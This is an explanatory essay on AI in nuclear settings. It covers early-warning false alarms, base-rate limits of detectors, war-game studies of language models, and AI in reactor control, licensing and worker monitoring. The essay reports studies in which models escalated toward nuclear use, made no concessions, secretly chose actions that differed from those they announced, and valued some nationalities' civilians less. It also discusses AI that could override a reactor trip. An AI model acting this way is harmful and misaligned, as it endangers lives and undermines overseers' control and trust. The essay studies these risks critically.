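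Petrov commanded the centre that checked these warnings. Chatham House, a London research institute, has pieced together what he did from interviews. He looked at readings from other satellites, which matched the warning, and asked for visual confirmation, which bad weather made impossible. He later said that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reported a false alarm anyway, for several reasons:

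- Five missiles from one base seemed far too few for an American first strike.
- No radar had confirmed them.
- The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which Petrov thought it could not technically do under those conditions.
- He had spent weeks debugging the main computer and knew that the satellites had been a rushed job.

Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. An officer who knew less about computers might have trusted the rating that made Petrov suspicious.

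A modern neural network might well have recognised the reflections, but only if its designers had examples to train it on or had thought to simulate them, and the satellites were new. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite the next year to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. It later changed the hardware and software to filter out such events, and by 2000 Russia had over fifteen years of data on misleading natural phenomena. A program trained on those data would be much better at spotting reflections than the one Petrov used, but it would have no such advantage with a phenomenon that nobody had recorded.

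Nobody knows how much depended on Petrov, who is often said to have saved the world. He showed courage and good judgement, but his superiors might also have recognised the error, and the Soviet Union might have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before firing. Former insiders disagree about how ready it was to launch on warning.

People in the same armed forces had made a fatal error just over three weeks earlier. On 1 September 1983, a Korean airliner flying on autopilot strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet radar operators had been following an American spy plane in the area, and when the two aircraft crossed paths, they lost the spy plane and began tracking the airliner instead. The pilot sent to intercept it reported flashing lights, which should have suggested a civilian aircraft, but his controllers raised no alarm and ordered him to fire. He shot it down, killing all 269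 people on board. Software that compared the aircraft's lights, route and radar track might have prevented this. A comparison of people with machines should include this case as well as Petrov's, which is much better known.

In November 1983, some Soviet intelligence officers wrongly suspected that a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear attack. Soviet intelligence had been collecting signs that the West was planning such an attack, and the exercise, called Able Archer, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put forces on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising American readiness in return. The Soviet forces stood down when the exercise ended.

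Perroots acted on instinct, and Chatham House attributes the outcome partly to luck. American warning systems had not raised an alarm about the Soviet alert, and a communications failure had kept some of the intelligence from people who needed it. Perroots later wrote that if he had known the full extent of the alert, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." Software that found and delivered the missing reports would have given him a more accurate picture of Soviet activity, but it might also have led him to recommend a more dangerous response if he misunderstood why the Soviets were acting as they were.

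### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. A Russian radar crew saw an unidentified missile above the Barents Sea, then saw it separate into sections. The crew was alarmed because, according to Frontline's *a close call*, an American submarine missile fired from that area could have reached the Russian mainland in ten minutes. Russian computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and sent a warning up the chain of command. Within minutes officers worked out from its path that it was not heading for Russia.

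Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crew. Better software could have matched the rocket to the notice if someone had entered it, and a clerk could have done the same by telephone.

Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Those in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) range from a former CIA official's "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" to that of Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, who rated the danger three out of ten. In the dramatic version, Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to fire, with his nuclear briefcase open in front of him. Podvig thinks the warning probably never reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day.

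The incident also exposes a weakness in Petrov's reasoning. Some Russian officers feared that an attack might begin with a single missile, exploded at high altitude to blind their radars. An officer or a program that dismissed small launches would miss such an attack. The small size of the apparent launch was reasonable evidence against an attack in 1983, but nobody should program a system to rule out an attack whenever a launch is small.

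### What the false alarms cannot show

These incidents are a poor test of whether people can tell a real attack from a false alarm, because none of them involved a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had a perfect record, and so would a computer that never raised an alarm.

The sample is also biased. If one of these false alarms had led to a nuclear launch, there might be nobody left to record it. Secrecy hides other cases, and even the Americans kept no record before June 1980 of false data from computer and communications faults, though NORAD officials thought it occurred two or three times a year. Historians are more likely to write about an officer who overruled a computer than about a computer that correctly ignored a forest fire.

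Hart and Goldwater reported that American warning officers held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, each prompted by a real physical signal or a change to the sensors. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events went on to a higher-level threat assessment. One was a piece of an old rocket falling from orbit, and another was a Soviet training exercise that included real submarine missile launches. The other two were the computer errors of November 1979 and 3 June 1980.

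The record is more useful for showing where faults enter. Of the four famous alarms, only Petrov's began with a detector that misread a natural signal. In 1979 and 1980 false data entered a display or a message, and in 1995 a letter did not reach the people who needed it. Supporters of AI in early warning mostly promise better recognition of signals, which would directly address the first kind of fault. Separate test computers, error-checking and a working telephone would have helped more with the others.

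### Why a very accurate detector can usually be wrong

Even a machine that was excellent at recognising missiles would have a problem, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system examines 10,000 ambiguous signals a year and that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years. The system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for only one harmless signal in a million.

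In 1,000 years it will examine about 10 million signals and raise about 10 false alarms. It will also raise 0.99 true alarms on average. The share of alarms that are false is therefore

10 ÷ (10 + 0.99) ≈ 91%.

So although this detector classifies almost every signal correctly, any attack it reports is probably a false alarm. The table shows the effect of improving the detector.

| Rate of false alarms (invented) | False alarms in 1,000 years | True alarms in 1,000 years | Share of alarms that are false |
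|---|---|---|---|
| One per million signals | 10 | 0.99 | about 91% |
| One per ten million signals | 1 | 0.99 | about 50% |
| One per 90 million signals | 0.11 | 0.99 | about 10% |

If the machine caught every attack instead of 99% of them, these shares would barely change. They depend much more on how often it mistakes something harmless for a missile.

This is an argument against launching missiles just because the detector has raised an alarm. It isn't an argument against buying the detector, since one false alarm a century would be a great improvement on the American system of 1979 and 1980. If a second system confirmed 99% of attacks and only one false alarm in 1,000, the share of false alarms in the first row would fall from 91% to about 1%, provided the two systems made their mistakes independently. Shared software or an officer's automation bias can undermine that independence.

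The answer also depends on politics. In a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack in the coming week is 1%, the first detector would examine about 190 signals that week, and an alarm would be about 98% likely to be real. The detector's accuracy is unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm, which satellites cannot measure. Petrov made this kind of judgement when he asked how the Americans would start a war. People can get it badly wrong, as some Soviet analysts did that autumn, and a leader who greatly overestimates the danger will believe false alarms however good the detector is.

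### Language models in invented crises

A leader also needs advice, and governments are already exploring language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for military planning and analysis. Researchers have tested several of these models by having them play national leaders or advisers.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024), all five models tested escalated simulated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Unlike most later studies, this one compared models with people, but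 the models it tested are now long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The scenarios included a threatened alliance, a contest for resources, fear of a first strike and a regime fighting to survive.

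On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war and were described in words, so that the models could not simply count steps on a scale. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, with no indication to the opponent that it was unintended.

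Both sides made nuclear threats or raised their nuclear alert in 95% of the games, which is different from using nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached each level in the games it played.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
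| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games, so one game more or fewer would move a figure by about seven points. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars also came from the accident rule. In one, it had chosen several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the accident turned these into an all-out exchange. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. It did so once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

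GPT-5.2 seemed much more likely to escalate under a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one. Payne warns that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. The most worrying result may be that no model made even a small concession, although eight of the options involved giving ground. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

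The rules of the game probably explain some of this. A player facing certain defeat on the last turn has nothing to lose, whereas a real leader who loses a province still has a country to govern and can usually ask for more time. The models also had information that this was a simulation in which nobody would die. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Some also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although the language should not affect the advice.

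### A broader test with less stable answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of the long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. They collected about 380,000 answers by giving each prompt five times to each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

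In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. These rates can't be compared directly with Payne's, which look far higher, because Payne's models had many turns in which to escalate, and one nuclear strike at any point counted for the whole game.

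The models' answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. A government could reduce this randomness to get more consistent advice, but that might only hide how close the model was to giving a different answer. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious.

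The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Across the models, the rate of nuclear threats or use averaged 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences bias. They did not put the same questions to human experts, so the results cannot show whether people would be calmer or more consistent.

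An informal test suggests a more troubling dependence on nationality. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to launch a conventional strike on a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fired in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A short test on a personal website is weak evidence about how a military system would behave, but the result matters for anyone who thinks that dignity belongs equally to everyone, because a program could make few errors overall and still treat some people's lives as worth less than others'.

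Fitoussi's test is also one of the few to include recent models. The main studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues used models that have since been replaced, and Jensen and colleagues say their findings apply only to the versions they tested. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed a real conflict involving Iran. They sensibly rated nuclear threats as much more likely than nuclear use, though some were too quick to predict that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The study tested forecasting, and a model that forecasts well may still recommend reckless action.

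None of these experiments tested a missile-warning system. A neural network that sorts infrared signals does not consider its reputation or bargain over territory, so a language model's threats in a war game are no reason to distrust such a network. The experiments also do not show what a real president would do after reading a model's advice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that existing AI could worsen a leader's blind spots and overwhelm the leader with information. A game between two computers cannot measure these effects.

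### Whether better models will close the gap

Optimists can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that AI has improved quickly and that the models in these studies were general-purpose products, not designed for nuclear advice. Developers could train a model to look for concessions, distrust its first answer and recommend waiting. They could also run it through a million simulated crises, whereas a new president may never have rehearsed one. Engineers can correct a mistake in every copy of a program, but much of what Petrov knew about faulty satellites left the service when he did. Nobody gave presidents the same tests, so it is unfair to assume they would have done better.

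They are right about the last point, and better models may well behave more sensibly. But League and Dawson argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows why the models escalate. The cause could be the text they learned from, their later training or the design of the games. A developer who does not know the cause might train a model to do well in war games without changing how it would behave in a real crisis. Copying also has a drawback, because every copy of a program can make the same mistake at the same moment. Human officers share training and prejudices but are rarely identical.

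Medical software can learn from scans with confirmed diagnoses, but nuclear war has no such set of correct answers, and better models do not change that. Experts can mark a missile report as true or false once the missile has landed or failed to appear, but they disagree about whether a given attack should be answered at all. Jensen and colleagues therefore built their benchmark without correct answers. Their partner, the AI company Scale AI, says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that it does not think AI should make nuclear decisions.

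Matlin (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes a stress test from a safety case. A war game is a stress test, which can expose a dangerous flaw. A safety case is an argument, open to outside inspection, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks cannot provide a safety case for this kind of model. If a model starts a nuclear war in a simulation, we have a reason not to rely on it, but even a thousand simulations in which it behaves well may cover only the situations its testers could imagine.

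### What a test could establish

Engineers can test warning software more thoroughly than a model's judgement about war. They can play the software recordings of harmless signals, check whether it detects real missile tests, and feed it simulated attacks while it runs on a computer cut off from the live system. They can also run it for years alongside the human team without letting it alert anyone, and examine every case where it and the team disagree.

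Even these tests would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a government had kept recordings of 10,000 ambiguous signals a year for fifty years, and the software classified all 500,000 correctly. We could then be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below about one in 167,000 signals, provided that future signals resembled the old ones. At 10,000 signals a year, that would still allow a false alarm about every 17 years. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in ten million would require a perfect score on about 30 million signals, or 3,000 years of recordings.

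Future signals might not resemble past ones, especially if an enemy tried to deceive the sensors, and nobody has recorded a launch of hundreds of missiles at once. Even if the software worked perfectly, a faulty chip downstream could change the zeros in its output to twos.

Human warning teams could not pass this test either, because nobody has proved that they make fewer than one serious error in ten million signals. The shooting down of the Korean airliner shows how badly people can misread a radar track. The lack of proof about machines is therefore no reason to leave detection to people alone. A government can reasonably add software that has done well in parallel trials, as long as the older sensors and the officers can still contradict it.

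Giving that software the power to launch would need much stronger evidence, because nobody can undo a mistaken launch, whereas a country with missile submarines can still retaliate after failing to detect an attack. Ten years of successful parallel trials would provide useful evidence of how the software handled harmless signals, but not of whether it could recognise a nuclear war, since none would have occurred during the trials.

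## Reactors, licensing and staff monitoring in civilian nuclear power

Automatic systems have shut down nuclear reactors without human approval for decades, and hardly anybody regards this as an affront to human dignity. Instruments measure pressure, temperature and other conditions inside the plant. When a reading passes a preset limit, the protection system inserts control rods into the reactor, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a trip. It is automatic because operators would often react too slowly.

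The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* treats a reactor trip, or rapid shutdown, as automation because the equipment follows rules that people wrote. In what the NRC calls an autonomous system, an algorithm trained on data determines both when the machine acts and what it does.

Heyns and Asaro objected to machines deciding to kill people. A reactor trip involves no decision to kill anyone, even if the trip is a mistake, so their arguments don't apply to it. The plant's neighbours have a right to protection from its radiation, but it is hard to see how having a person trip the reactor instead of a machine would show them more respect.

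### Three Mile Island

The most serious accident at an American commercial reactor happened because operators overrode a safety system that was working. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped sending water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically and added more water. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators cut this flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and part of the core overheated and melted. If they had left the emergency pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

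The operators had misleading instruments and bad training, which weakens what looks like a strong argument for letting machines decide. A light on the panel showed that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed. No gauge showed how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank. That level was rising, and they had learned never to let the tank fill up. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer recording them fell more than an hour and a half behind.

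The same type of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A crew member recalls in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that they also turned off the emergency pumps, because "we were told to do it that way". The incident did little harm because their reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, another at the Tennessee Valley Authority and an NRC official each recognised the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators.

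A program trained on the procedures of 1979 might have cut the water, as the operators did. One designed to find the fault that best explained all the readings might have identified a leak, because the pressure was falling while the level in the tank rose. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes software of this kind, PRO-AID, which combines sensor data with prior estimates of how likely each fault is. Dave's example involves a sensor that gives false readings. In 1979, a light wired to the valve's actual position would have been a cheaper solution than such software.

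The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses Three Mile Island as an example of a "moral crumple zone", in which the people nominally in charge of an automated system absorb the blame when it fails. Operators blamed in this way have a real complaint about dignity. The same can happen to an operator who has watched an AI run a reactor smoothly for ten years and then has two minutes to work out what it is doing wrong.

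### Stopping and starting

If a protection system stops a reactor unnecessarily, the owner loses money and the grid needs electricity from somewhere else. If it fails to stop a reactor that is overheating, people may die. Designers can therefore set it to stop the reactor whenever there is doubt. A machine with authority to start a reactor or raise its power should not act when there is doubt, because its mistakes can create a new danger. The comparison with a reactor protection system therefore holds for a machine that can only block a missile launch, but not for one that can launch missiles.

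The distinction works only if stopping leads to a safe state. A reactor that has just shut down still produces roughly 6 or 7 percent of its full heat, which its cooling systems must remove. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out power to their cooling systems. An unfired missile stays in its silo, so the case for letting a machine block an action is simpler for missiles than for reactors, leaving aside any loss of deterrence.

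An AI that ran a reactor would adjust pumps, move control rods, and lower and raise the power. In a comment to the NRC, a member of the public recalled being nervous as an industrial press closed automatically, and asked whether AI might withdraw control rods by itself as the fuel ran down. The NRC answered that it was preparing for possible future uses of AI.

The obvious safeguard is to let the AI control the reactor within set limits and keep a simple automatic shutdown system, or trip, that it cannot override. If the AI withdrew the control rods too far, the trip would shut the reactor down. People would still decide how much danger to accept, because they would set the limits. This safeguard would be lost if the AI could change the limits. It would also be lost if the AI could dismiss a trip signal as false, because the AI could then keep the reactor running despite a warning, which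 is much the same power as being able to start it.

### What regulators allow

The NRC's 2023 plan sorts possible uses of AI in nuclear plants into five levels, which correspond roughly to the loop terms.

| NRC level | What the machine does | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | Nothing | No AI to supervise |
| 1: Insight | Gives guidance that would not affect safety or control | In the loop |
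| 2: Collaboration | Recommends actions that could affect safety, which a person checks and carries out | In the loop |
| 3: Operation | Decides and acts while a person supervises | On the loop |
| 4: Fully autonomous | Runs and adapts the system without relying on a person | Out of the loop |

The NRC says higher levels may need closer scrutiny, but it does not rule out level 4. The plan is not a regulation, so it neither permits nor forbids any particular system.

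Canadian, British and American regulators also consider how much harm a failure could do. Their paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) distinguishes AI that helps to design a safety system from AI that controls one. Either kind of failure could be serious, but engineers have time to check a design, while operators may not have time to check a control signal. When there isn't time, either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must be able to contain its failures.

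The regulators write that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot provide much assurance for most AI systems. They recommend the simplest technology that will do the job. They think AI may be hard to justify in some uses because the consequences of failure would be so serious. In other uses, AI could clearly protect people. For example, a machine that handled radioactive material inside a sealed box would reduce workers' exposure, which might be well worth the small risk of damage to the box.

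They also warn that an AI could affect the reactor indirectly. If it recommended less maintenance on a turbine, the turbine could trip more often, shutting the reactor down each time and putting needless strain on its safety systems.

The regulators say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. The NRC separately assessed its own rules for gaps, finishing in October 2024. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC data scientist said the existing regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt". One of the gaps described in Nuclear Engineering International concerns guidance on keeping control rooms habitable in an accident, with clean air and low radiation. If no one worked in the control room, the guidance might only need to protect the equipment.

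Several developers of very small reactors want to monitor them remotely, with no one in the control room, and Westinghouse has designed its eVinci reactor to run largely by itself. American rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor, so a plant without one would need an exemption or a different rule. The best argument for allowing this, which has little to do with AI, is that a very small reactor produces much less heat after a shutdown than a large one. Some designs can also lose that heat without pumps, so shutting the reactor down comes closer to making it safe.

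The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes civilian nuclear power and sets safety standards for it, has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. The publication is part of a series that presents good practices and practical examples, so it is not binding. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called AI and nuclear power a "structural alliance" at its symposium in December 2025, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. At the same event, Rian Bahran, a US Department of Energy official, showed a slide predicting less than 5% human intervention during normal operations.

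Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told 404 Media that this was unheard of in other safety-critical systems, which usually emphasise meaningful human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that people would lose the knowledge needed to step in. The slide's figure is hard to interpret because a reactor running steadily may need little intervention anyway. People matter most during abnormal operation, and they will be worse at intervening if they have had no practice.

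### Whether AI has made plants safer

AI already advises staff at many plants. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (October 2026) quoted a report in *IEEE Spectrum* that nearly all 94 American reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year, and that most had accepted. One assistant, Atomic Canyon's NIVA, helps staff search huge collections of documents. It was piloted for six months, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The head of Atomic Canyon told Axios, in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), that AI should help workers do more and not replace them.

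Such a tool might have helped before Three Mile Island, because an operator who searched it for a stuck valve and a rising water level might have found the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer's analysis. But the manufacturer and the NRC already had that analysis and did not act on it.

Developers mostly publish figures for the time their tools save, which do not show whether plants have become safer. Severe accidents are too rare to show this quickly either. If one happened in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, a fleet of 94 reactors would have about one a century, too few to tell whether AI had halved the rate. Regulators could more easily measure changes in workers' radiation doses, unnecessary reactor shutdowns and equipment failures. If AI reduced these over several years without causing new problems, that would be good evidence of a benefit, although it would not show how the AI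 would perform in a severe accident.

### The duty to control a dangerous activity

In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act and to inform residents. It held that a state must supervise dangerous industries and regulate how they obtain licences, operate and protect the public.

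The judgment is easy to apply to nuclear power. It does not require a human to operate the controls, so a state could meet its duty with an automatic system that protected people better than operators did. But the state would have to understand the system well enough to supervise it, because a regulator that could not tell whether an AI was safe would have trouble showing that it had controlled the danger.

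The Court also found a violation because Turkish courts had given two mayors suspended fines worth about ten euros each and held no one to account for the deaths. After a reactor accident, a government could not end its inquiry once it found a software error. It would also have to investigate who approved the software and which warnings they had ignored. Responsibility gaps are easier to prevent in civilian nuclear power than in a nuclear war, because a licence names an operator and the courts would still be working after an accident.

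### Neighbours who wanted a court

People who live near a reactor may want a say before anything goes wrong. In 1991 ten residents of villages within four to five kilometres of the Mühleberg plant in Switzerland asked the government to refuse the plant an indefinite licence and close it, according to Global Health Rights' *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland*. The government extended the licence, and the residents could not appeal to any court.

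Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before a tribunal when a dispute directly decides someone's civil rights. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights decided by twelve votes to eight that Article 6 did not apply to residents' challenge to a nuclear plant's licence. The residents had a right to protection from physical harm, but they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger, so the Court found the link between the licence and that right too remote.

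Pettiti (1997), in a dissent that six other judges joined in *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland*, pointed out that the residents objected to having no way to get the plant's safety conditions reviewed, and had not challenged Switzerland's choice of nuclear power. The Convention's former commission had considered the case first and agreed with the residents. But Trechsel (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel*, stressed that authorising a nuclear plant was a matter of national importance and heated public debate.

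Residents near another Swiss plant, Beznau, lost a similar case, *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000). The European Court of Human Rights again found no proof of a serious, specific and imminent danger. This time the vote was twelve to five, and the majority said each state should decide through its own democratic process how best to regulate nuclear power.

The majority was right that courts should not choose a country's energy policy. But under its test, residents must prove the danger before they can get the hearing where they might prove it. Most reactor accidents are also unlikely until shortly before they happen, when it is too late for a lawsuit to help.

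Other laws give neighbours more rights. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that Switzerland joined in 2014, requires governments to let the public take part in decisions about nuclear plants, to publish their reasons, and to provide a way to challenge the decisions. The United States has not joined. Mühleberg's neighbours eventually reached a Swiss court, which limited the plant's licence in 2012. They lost when the country's highest court overturned that ruling a year later, but judges had considered their arguments and explained the result.

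### Who understands the safety case

AI in licensing deserves more attention from people living near reactors than AI that adjusts a pump, because the published reasons for a licensing decision are worth much less if nobody can explain them. The United States has given officials at most 18 months to license commercial reactor designs, as Nuclear News reported in *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025). Its national laboratories are working with AI companies to speed up licensing.

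The Department of Energy (2026) describes a test that its laboratories ran with Microsoft and Everstar. Everstar's software converted a safety analysis in the department's format into sections of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in a day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks, and listed the missing information. An expert judged the result to be good. The department also cites a study which found that AI could cut document preparation and review times by up to half. Dave estimates that another process could shorten regulatory review by 65% and save up to 77% of the labour.

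If slow paperwork keeps a safer reactor from replacing an older plant, these savings could protect people. They could also free engineers to look for hazards. But the department was reporting on its own project, which involved a generic reactor design, and it gave no count of errors.

The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which Guerra and Khlaaf wrote, rejects the idea that licensing consists mainly of paperwork. Their argument goes roughly like this:

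1. The people responsible for a nuclear plant must understand its risks and control them.
2. They gain much of this understanding by working out what could go wrong and how to prevent it.
3. The licensing documents record that work.
4. If AI writes the documents, a company can have the record without having done the work.

Guerra and Khlaaf add that generative AI makes subtle errors, that automation bias would lead reviewers to miss them, and that careful checking could take longer than writing the documents by hand. Some of their evidence is out of date because it comes from models that companies have since replaced with much better ones. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower.

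The argument about understanding does not depend on error rates, because a company could have a flawless safety case and still not know what to do in an accident the document does not cover. The AI might not be able to help during the accident either, since damaged sensors might mislead it just as they misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

How much this matters depends on what the AI writes. Everstar's software was converting an existing analysis, and people learn little about a reactor by reformatting text. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument is much stronger against letting AI produce the safety analysis itself. They quote a review by two NASA researchers, who found no substantiated evidence that language models could write safety arguments reliably and warned that automation might "set the human up to fail" as a checker.

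The regulator, the NRC, also planned in 2026 to use AI in licensing, inspections and the initial check of whether an application is complete, and to try out AI agents. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, Graham (2026) reports that an NRC official said AI is shortening reviews. The Department of Energy's team plans to have a "reviewing agent" check AI-written applications before anyone submits them. If the applicant's software and the regulator's software miss the same kinds of error, a mistake could pass through every stage.

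Such a mistake could stay hidden for many years. Verma and Williams (2025) point out in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* that engineers decided the height of Fukushima's seawall and the position of its emergency generators before construction began. Those decisions made the accident worse decades later.

The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting. The dignity argument does not support a complete ban. Using software to format a table or find a missing page does not wrong a reactor's neighbours. But they have a strong claim that a named official should decide whether the risk is acceptable, and should be able to explain that decision to them and respond to their objections. One test would be to have the official and the applicant's engineers answer questions at a public hearing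 without help from the software that drafted or reviewed the documents.

That claim is strongest for questions about values. Regulators generally require companies to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, taking cost and social factors into account. Software can estimate how many cancers a thicker wall would prevent, but someone has to defend the judgment that the wall is too expensive.

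Guerra and Khlaaf also object that the public would bear more risk so that technology companies could power their data centres. Treating people who live near a reactor as a mere means to cheap computing would violate their dignity in Kant's sense, whether AI or people wrote the licence application. The objection is weaker if the reactor also supplies homes, or if the neighbours had a fair say and a fair share of the benefits.

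### Judging the workers

After Three Mile Island, American plants introduced fitness-for-duty programmes to guard against alcohol and drug abuse, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Staff now take random tests, and supervisors watch for odd behaviour. American rules have long required a doctor to discuss a positive drug test with the worker before confirming a violation, and have let workers contest the result.

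Insiders pose a real danger to nuclear plants. In 2014 someone wrecked a turbine at the Doel plant in Belgium by draining its lubricating oil, and years of investigation failed to identify the culprit. Human rights law therefore allows considerable intrusion into workers' privacy. In *Wretlund v. Sweden* (2004), a cleaner at a nuclear plant complained that compulsory drug and alcohol tests violated her right to private life. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the tests interfered with her privacy but rejected her complaint because public safety justified them.

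A urine test detects a specific substance, whereas software that combined door records, messages and camera footage into a risk score would be used to predict what someone might do. Most of the people it flagged would probably be innocent. Suppose one worker in 1,000 is planning sabotage, and the software has a 90% chance of flagging that worker and a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. It would flag about 20 innocent people and, on average, 0.9 saboteurs, so about 96% of the people flagged would be innocent.

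Holding twenty conversations may be reasonable if it helps prevent sabotage, and supervisors who rely on gossip may be less accurate and more prejudiced than the software. The score could therefore be a good reason to talk to someone, but it would not justify dismissing them without listening to them first.

Dignity matters more in staff monitoring than anywhere else in civilian nuclear power. A worker flagged by an AI system can be given a hearing, unlike the people of a city targeted in a nuclear strike. Unusual door records, for example, may come from a worker who keeps going back to check a valve he doesn't trust. An AI system can do the first screening, but respect for him requires that a person hear his explanation and have the authority to change the result.

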